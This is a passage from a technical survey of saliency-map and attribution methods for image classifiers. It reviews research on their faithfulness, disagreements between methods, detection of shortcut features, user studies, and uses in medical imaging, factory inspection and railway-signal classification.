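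They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether its attribution had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images all five methods performed close to random guessing.

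The image experiment changed single pixels, and few people read a heatmap one pixel at a time, so its result is less damaging than it sounds. But Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, so looking at whole regions doesn't avoid the problem in principle. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for methods that score groups.

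### Plain gradients and Sobol indices

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which are linear but not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can use gradients to tell whether a model responds to a small enough change in a feature. How small depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient. In model B, lowering the input from 1 to 0 lowers the score by 1, whereas extrapolating from the slope of −1 would predict a rise of 1.

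Total Sobol indices have neither property. In the bicycle example, where the score was $M_1 M_2$, they add up to 8/7, not to the 3/4 by which the full photograph's score exceeds the average. They aren't linear because each index is a share of the total variance. Adding a region with a strong separate effect lowers the indices of the existing regions, even though the effects of those regions are unchanged.

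Sobol indices still fail at one of the same tasks, predicting whether revealing a region raises or lowers the score. They have no sign, so no rule that uses only total indices can do better than guessing.

A total Sobol index of zero supports a stronger conclusion than an Integrated Gradients attribution of zero. It means that fading the region towards the baseline never changes the score, which rules out a case like model C, where effects cancel along the path. But the network could still respond if something other than that baseline appeared in the region.

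### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen for that task. For example, a person can test whether a model responds to a watermark by changing the watermark's pixels at random many times and checking whether the output changes. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change as the pixels change, any sizeable effect must extend over a range of pixel values, so a person will find it with enough random trials.

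They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough for a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output changes no faster than its input. That many runs would have a more than 90% chance of detecting a change of over 1% in the output from a 5% change in the pixels, with no false alarms. A default Sobol heatmap needs about a fifth as many runs, and the number required for this test grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

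Someone who wants to know only what happens when a particular patch of plain background covers the watermark needs far less computation, just two runs of the network per photograph. The answer is exact for that patch, but it doesn't cover other ways of changing the watermark.

### When two maps disagree

People who use these methods often see conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found the methods disagreed. Most said methods disagreed if they picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. All but one thought the importance values were not comparable between methods.

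The researchers then compared six methods. On photographs classified by ResNet-18, LIME and a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two of the gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of only 0.001. However, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions outlined by hand, while the gradient methods scored single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP also work in a similar way, by removing regions, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

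The results are easier to interpret for a network that used seven features to rate criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs strongly disagreed with each other. This is expected, because the first pair measures slopes, while the second multiplies slopes by the distance from a baseline.

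Two such maps can give a feature opposite signs and both be right. For model B, the gradient is −1 because a small increase in the feature lowers the score, while Integrated Gradients gives +1 because the score is higher than at the baseline. One data scientist described a loan denial for which one method gave bankruptcy a positive contribution and another gave it a negative one. The data scientist would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation, but both signs could have been correct if the methods measured different things.

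Disagreement between two heatmaps indicates an error when both are meant to measure the same quantity. For example, if two Sobol heatmaps use the same baseline, grid and mask distribution but rank the regions very differently, at least one needs more masks.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, about half of them from universities, to choose between conflicting explanations of the risk network. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7%. Some said they believed one method was generally better (33%), and others that the explanation matched their intuition better (32%), which is a judgement of plausibility. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements in their daily work or didn't know how to resolve them, but this figure comes from only 14 people.

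*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree about them. This might make the explanations less confusing for users, but it changes the network, and agreement produced by training is not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

### Stating the question

A more direct response is to state which question a map answers. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies these questions in two ways. The first is whether a question concerns one class alone ("Why husky?") or compares it with an alternative ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The second is whether it concerns a single class or a broader group, as in "Why dog?"

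These questions need different scores. Suppose the shape of an animal's head adds 3 to both the husky and shih-tzu logits, and its pale eyes add 2 to only the husky logit.

| Question | Score to explain | Effect of head | Effect of eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why husky? | Husky logit | 3 | 2 |
| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Husky logit minus shih-tzu logit | 0 | 2 |

The total probability of all dog breeds is a suitable score for the question "Why dog?" With that score, the eyes might hardly matter, because hiding them would mostly move probability from one breed to another. A gradient map of the husky probability is already comparative, because the formula given earlier compares the husky logit with every other logit.

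Elisha and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests mostly cover questions about a single class. They propose four new measures and apply them to ten methods. Their classification would help with disagreements about classes, but not with those in the risk network, where all the methods explained the same output. To understand the disagreements there, users also need to know what change to the input each method is based on, such as a small step or a complete removal.

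### Looking for an unknown shortcut

A main use of heatmaps is to find shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. The standard example is the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. But the people who demonstrate this use often already know the shortcut. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests what happens when the user doesn't know it.

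They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. To test whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that it had assigned to other classes. They classified a network as relying on the shortcut if this changed its answer to the class trained with the signal more than 85% of the time, and as normal if the rate was below 10% for all classes and signals. This check is a direct query of the kind that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

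The researchers then compared heatmaps using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the weight tests. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays. The ideal map highlights only the tag.

| Maps compared | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
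| Normal network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A bright tag on a heatmap is weak evidence of a shortcut. The maps highlight the tag when the network uses it (first row), but the scores are not much lower when the network ignores it (second row), so the maps tend to highlight the tag then too. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the shortcut network (0.71).

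The third row represents someone who has only ordinary images and doesn't know about the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't clearly reveal a problem here. For guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps look much the same. The other methods' maps differ more, but this is hard to interpret because noisy maps from two sound networks could also differ. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

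They also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how much a network relies on concepts that the user names, and a method that finds influential training images. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
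|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues stress that only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut network. SmoothGrad still seems to have helped a little, since people who saw its maps rated the shortcut network one point lower than the normal one, while those without explanations rated it the same or higher. But the SmoothGrad group's rating of 3 is neutral and would not stop anyone from using the faulty network.

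### A bright corner with nothing in it

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written largely by an AI model, describes a small experiment comparing an ordinary network that tells cats from cars with one that learned to rely on a small white marker in a corner of the image. The table shows how often the brightest point of each map fell on the marker's position.

| Network | Images | Gradient saliency | Grad-CAM |
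|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | With marker | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut | With marker | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut | Without marker | 56% | 92% |

The images in the last row had no marker, yet Grad-CAM's peak was nearly always in the same corner. Birchfield concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector when the marker is absent. A peak there could count as a detection or a false alarm, depending on what the user wants to know.

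For someone checking the network, the highlighted corner counts as a detection, because the network does have a fault connected with that corner. The map highlights it even in photographs without the marker, so an engineer who didn't know about the marker might become suspicious after looking through many photographs and seeing the same empty corner highlighted in nearly all of them.

The highlighted corner may mislead someone who wants to know why the network called this particular photograph a car. The map could be showing only that adding a marker there would change the score, much like the feature leakage in BlockMNIST. But if the network has learned that a marker means "cat", the absence of one may be real evidence for "car", and the map would be correct to mark the corner as important. Replacing the corner with other ordinary background would help to separate these cases. If the score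 hardly changes, the corner's present contents probably didn't matter.

Grad-CAM may also have highlighted the corner because its averaging can brighten positions that don't affect the output. The ordinary network's 0% makes a general preference for corners unlikely, but Birchfield gives no figure for that network on images without the marker. The experiment also used a marker in a fixed position, which is much easier to notice across many maps than a blurred background.

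### Do heatmaps help people predict a network?

A person who understands how a network decides should be able to predict its answers on new images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's answers, with or without heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images shown without heatmaps, so they could not read the answer off a map.

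In the first of three tasks, the network told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it separated two families of plants by their leaves, which untrained people find hard. The third used ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the network had misclassified. The table shows participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no maps. As a control, one group saw maps that marked visually striking areas and had nothing to do with the network.

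| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM was the most helpful method for the huskies and wolves. By the last session, people who had seen its maps predicted 84% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 63% for people without maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave statistically significant improvements. On the leaves, only gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave significant improvements. No method helped with the foxes.

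Colin and colleagues found that methods with better deletion scores were not more useful to people, and if anything were slightly less so. The best predictor of failure was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. The location is enough if one class has snow behind the animal and the other has grass. But if the map highlights the ears of foxes in both classes, it doesn't show whether the ears' length, shape or colour matters. This explanation of the failures is plausible, but the study had only three tasks, which differed in other ways too.

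A later study, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), suggests that heatmaps give even specialists limited help. It analysed results from 166 graduates in information and communication technology. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with heatmaps, then estimated ResNet50's accuracy on that class and predicted which of six other photographs it would classify correctly.

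| Map | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18 percentage points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20 percentage points | 39% |
| LIME | 21 percentage points | 40% |

Grad-CAM did significantly better than LIME on both tasks, and better than guided backpropagation on the first. This may be partly because only the Grad-CAM maps were laid over a clearly visible photograph. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the study's seven mathematical measures, so those measures did not identify the most helpful method.

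The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether any of the maps helped. Participants' error rates were only slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. ResNet50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so someone who always predicted that it would be right would probably have made fewer mistakes, unless the test photographs were unusually difficult. Participants still rated their satisfaction with the explanations at about 4 out of 5 for all three methods.

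## Uses on medical, industrial and natural images

### Locating disease on chest X-rays

A doctor who receives an AI system's diagnosis may also see a heatmap of the image. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a 2025 study with X-rays of the shoulder, arm and hand, gives a common reason for including the map, which is to let the doctor judge whether the AI's answer came from the appropriate part of the image. This works only if the map is faithful. If it highlights healthy bone, the doctor can't tell whether the error came from the network or the heatmap method.

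One benchmark compared how well heatmaps and radiologists find disease on chest X-rays. The researchers trained DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4 classifiers on CheXpert, a large public collection, and studied ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on all three types of network, and Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion on DenseNet121 alone.

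Two radiologists outlined each finding, and their outlines served as the correct answer. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to give a human score for comparison. A program turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping only the pixels above a threshold. The main measure was

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area inside both outlines}}{\text{area inside at least one outline}}$$

which is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for separate ones. The second measure was the hit rate, which works like the Pointing Game. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally did best, but it still fell well short of the radiologists.

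| Grad-CAM compared with radiologists | Overlap | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall | 24.0% | 29.4% |
| Shortfall for lung lesions, the largest | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| Findings on which it did significantly worse | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Findings on which it did significantly better | 2 of 10 | None |

Its overlap was lower for small, elongated or irregularly shaped findings. It also tended to draw one large area around several separate ones.

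Grad-CAM overlapped more with the "correct" outlines than the radiologists did on atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and on consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), where its overlap was 128% higher. Since overlap can't exceed 1, the two groups of radiologists must have had an average overlap below 0.44 with each other on consolidation, so the "correct" outlines were themselves uncertain.

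All these scores measure plausibility, meaning agreement with radiologists. They can't establish whether a map is faithful, as the results for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers show. The networks scored 0.969 at detecting these devices, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet Grad-CAM's overlap was only 0.163, and its brightest point fell on a device in only 35.5% of cases. The networks may have relied on something else, such as signs of severe illness in patients who need these devices, or the maps may have been too coarse. If a tube is a quarter as wide as one square of Grad-CAM's grid, even a map that marks exactly the squares the tube crosses has an overlap of only about 0.25.

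The researchers acknowledge they can't tell whether the networks or the heatmap methods were at fault. Removal tests, like those on the breast scans described earlier, would give more direct evidence. The researchers have released outlines for 234 of the X-rays as a public dataset, CheXlocalize.

### Do heatmaps help doctors?

The chest X-ray maps agreed better with the radiologists when the networks were more confident, although the rank correlation over all findings was only 0.285. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a related pattern for colorectal polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. All four AI algorithms in the study diagnosed polyps more accurately when the heatmap covered more of the polyp, so the study advises doctors to aim for a diagnosis whose heatmap covers as much of it as possible.

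This use needs only a reliable link between the map's position and the algorithm's errors, even if the map isn't faithful. A hospital could check for that link on its own images. But the link might weaken if doctors kept taking new pictures until the map looked right.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a more direct benefit. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. However, some of the gain may have come from having already seen the images. A heatmap also shows where the network suspects a tumour, so the radiologists may have benefited from the network's opinion rather than from an explanation of it.

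A better experiment compares doctors working alone, doctors who see the AI's answer, and doctors who see both the answer and a heatmap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes such an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with both the answer and SmoothGrad maps. The review treats the 0.8-percentage-point increase from adding the maps as no real gain. When an explanation led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

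The review found heatmaps and similar explanations in 37 (72.5%) of the studies it covered, and doctors generally liked them. In one study, 97 participants gave Grad-CAM high ratings for understandability and trust. But the neurosurgeons' results show that doctors can do almost as well without the maps. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, another 2026 review, advises doctors to treat heatmaps as one aid to a decision, not as proof that a model is safe.

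### Lighting and camera angle in a factory

An engineer who uses a network to inspect welds may care less about which parts of an image affect the network's output than about which changes in the factory could make it unreliable. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* uses Sobol indices to measure the effects of such changes. The method varies the brightness, rotation and tilt of the whole image, rather than masking regions, and calculates how much of the variation in the network's output each change causes.

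The researchers, some of whom work at BMW, trained a ResNet18 to tell good aluminium welds from five kinds of defect. They then made 1,000 versions of one photograph by varying its brightness from zero to twice the original, rotating it up to 30 degrees either way, and tilting it up to 20 degrees either way.

They calculated the indices by fitting a polynomial to the network's outputs, a technique called generalized polynomial chaos. The polynomial is a sum of terms that are uncorrelated under the chosen distribution of inputs, so their variances add up. Suppose the fitted polynomial for two variables is

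$$f = 3 + 2A + B + AB$$

where $A$ depends only on brightness and $B$ only on rotation, and both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The total variance is then $4 + 1 + 1 = 6$. The Sobol indices are 4/6 for brightness alone, 1/6 for rotation alone and 1/6 for their interaction, so they follow directly from the coefficients. For the welds, the polynomial had three variables and terms up to the fourth order, which makes only 35 coefficients.

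The table gives the indices for the weld classifier. The total for each variable is the sum of its row.

| Variable | Alone | With brightness | With rotation | With tilt | All three together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.171 | – | 0.030 | 0.162 | 0.061 | 0.424 |
| Rotation | 0.110 | 0.030 | – | 0.096 | 0.061 | 0.297 |
| Tilt | 0.370 | 0.162 | 0.096 | – | 0.061 | 0.689 |

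The paper's text gives 0.03 as the separate influence of both brightness and rotation, but its table lists this figure as their interaction. Tilt matters most, since fixing it would remove 37% of the variance on average, while fixing both brightness and rotation would remove 31%.

The second test used a classifier that checks the emblems on new cars in BMW's factories. The researchers used an adjustable lamp and an angle scale to take 100 photographs at different light levels and angles. Brightness alone accounted for 0.229 of the variance, rotation alone for 0.368 and their interaction for 0.403. The effect of the lighting therefore depends heavily on the emblem's angle, and an engineer who tested the two separately could miss this.

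These figures are rough. The polynomial's relative error was 0.23, four times as large as for the welds, and the interaction's figure is only slightly higher than rotation's. The angles also covered a full turn, so −180 and 180 degrees give the same picture, but the polynomial can give them different scores.

### What changing the whole image avoids

Using Sobol indices in this way avoids several faults of region masks. It needs no baseline, so it can't overlook part of the picture for matching the baseline. The images are closer to those the network could be given in use, especially the BMW photographs, which came from a real camera. Light and angle can plausibly vary independently, while the contents of neighbouring regions usually don't. With two or three variables instead of 121, the researchers can list every interaction and plot the polynomial to see whether more light raises or lowers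 the score.

Another fault is that the indices are shares of variance, so they don't show whether any of the changes would alter the network's answer. A further fault is that the researchers explained the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of the probability $p$. On this scale, a rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.999 counts slightly more than a rise from 0.5 to 0.9, although only the second would matter much to an inspector.

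The Sobol indices also depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If emblems on the production line are never rotated by more than a few degrees, indices computed over a full turn may rank light and angle wrongly. But an engineer can measure how much light and angle vary in the factory and choose the ranges to match. Region masks have no such natural range, because parts of a real scene don't fade to grey.

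The weld results come from a single photograph, and the researchers don't establish whether the results hold for other photographs. The indices also don't show which part of a weld the network uses, so they can't replace a heatmap for that purpose.

### From regions to concepts

Colin and colleagues suggested that heatmaps failed to help people with the foxes because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. *CRAFT* (2023) describes a later method from Fel and colleagues that is meant to show what the evidence is. The method applies Sobol indices to concepts, which are patterns of activity inside the network that recur across many images.

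1. Collect images that the network assigns to one class, whether or not it is right, and cut them into smaller crops.
2. Run each crop through the network up to a late layer and record the activations there.
3. Factor the activations into a small number of concepts.
4. Multiply the amount of each concept by a random mask value, rebuild the activations and run the remaining layers. Repeat this many times and calculate a total Sobol index for each concept.
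5. Use an attribution method to produce a heatmap showing where each concept appears in an image.

The third step uses non-negative matrix factorization. If $A$ is a table of activations with one row per crop, it looks for two smaller tables, with no negative numbers, such that

$$A \approx U W^{\mathsf{T}}$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Suppose a layer has three channels, and the factorization finds the concepts (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A person names these concepts "snow" and "fur" after looking at the crops that contain the most of each. A crop with activations (4, 3, 3) then contains two units of snow and one of fur. A mask value of 0.5 for snow and 1 for fur changes the activations to (2, 3, 2). Snow gets a high Sobol index if the class score varies a lot with its mask value.

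Fel's thesis compares this factorization with clustering and principal component analysis. Clustering allows each crop only one concept. Principal component analysis reproduces the activations more accurately, but can produce negative values, which a ReLU layer cannot output.

If a concept seems to mix several things, the program takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factors their activations at an earlier layer. To test whether this second factorization makes concepts clearer, the researchers asked people to find the odd one out among five crops, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. It raised the success rate from 70.2% to 74.8% for machine-learning experts and from 61.1% to 67.0% for other people. Only the improvement for non-experts was statistically significant.

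### Are concepts more useful than heatmaps?

*CRAFT* repeats Colin and colleagues' experiment, in which people predict a network's answers. The table again shows participants' accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanation. ACE is an earlier method that finds concepts by grouping similar image segments.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method for each task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
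| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped most with the huskies and wolves. By the last session, people shown its concepts and heatmaps correctly predicted 95.5% of the network's answers, compared with 84.1% for those shown Grad-CAM. On the leaves, CRAFT was barely ahead of the best heatmap methods. These comparisons are indirect, because the heatmap methods' figures come from the earlier study's participants.

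On the fox images, people who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than people who saw none. CRAFT tries to show what the evidence is, which heatmaps don't do, so this result counts against the idea that heatmaps failed there only because they lack that information. CRAFT's concepts may have been too hard to interpret, or the network's mistakes may have had no simple pattern.

The researchers also tested whether Sobol indices rank concepts well. They removed or added concepts in a ResNet50V2 in order of importance and measured how quickly the class score changed. It changed faster with the Sobol ranking than with the ranking from TCAV, which uses the slope of the score in the direction of a concept. The test is somewhat circular because it removes a concept by setting it to zero, and the Sobol masks also fade concepts towards zero. Using deletion scores to judge a Sobol heatmap has a similar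 problem.

### Which faults carry over to concepts?

Using concepts solves part of the baseline problem. The amount of a concept can't be negative, so zero is a natural value for its absence, and the program doesn't have to cover parts of the image with grey squares. But a concept that is already absent from an image gets an index of zero for that image, even if its absence matters. For example, CRAFT can't show that a network labels an image "husky" partly because it contains no snow.

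Masking concepts in an inner layer, like masking pixels, can give the rest of the network unfamiliar inputs. If fur and eyes nearly always appear together, a mask that keeps one and removes the other may create activations that no real image produces. The total Sobol indices also don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the network's output, and they can't distinguish concepts that must be present together from concepts that can replace each other.

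CRAFT adds another source of error because its indices cover only the part of the activations that the factorization captures, so they can miss something the network depends on heavily. *CRAFT* reports that some concepts are hard to name and that the factorization can have more than one solution, although the results varied little between runs. The heatmaps in the last step also have the faults of whichever attribution method produces them.

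CRAFT passed a version of the weight test. The concepts it found in a ResNet50V2 with random weights looked very different from those it found in trained networks, though the only evidence is example pictures.

### White railway signals

Fel tried the Sobol method and CRAFT on networks that classify French railway signals. The FRSign dataset contains more than 100,000 images of six types of signal, taken from 393 video sequences of train journeys. Images from one sequence look alike, so Fel put each whole sequence in either the training set or the test set. A ResNet50 reached 92% accuracy.

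Fel compared seven attribution methods using deletion and insertion scores on 100 images, and considered RISE, Sobol and SmoothGrad the most faithful. For red, yellow and violet signals, the heatmaps highlighted the lights. Some of the network's apparent mistakes were on images with wrong labels. In other images, the camera had distorted the light so much that a person would probably have given the same answer as the network.

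For white signals, however, the heatmaps highlighted places away from the lights, and not always the same places, even when the network classified the signals correctly. Fel could see that something was odd but not what the network was using. CRAFT gave a more specific clue, as the most important concept for white signals seemed to be a distortion along the image borders. Fel suspects a bias in the dataset and recommends collecting a wider range of images.

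This diagnosis is still a hypothesis because it rests on example crops. Replacing the borders of white-signal images and checking whether the network changes its answer would test it directly. If the diagnosis is right, the heatmaps were useful because they looked wrong, even though they would have scored low on a test of overlap with the lights.

The heatmaps for the other colours were reassuring because they highlighted only the bright lights, but they may have hidden similar faults. Using CRAFT, Fel also found less important concepts that contributed to the scores for red, yellow, orange and violet signals. He calls them "support concepts" and suggests that some could be shortcuts that don't show up on heatmaps, which emphasise only the most important areas.
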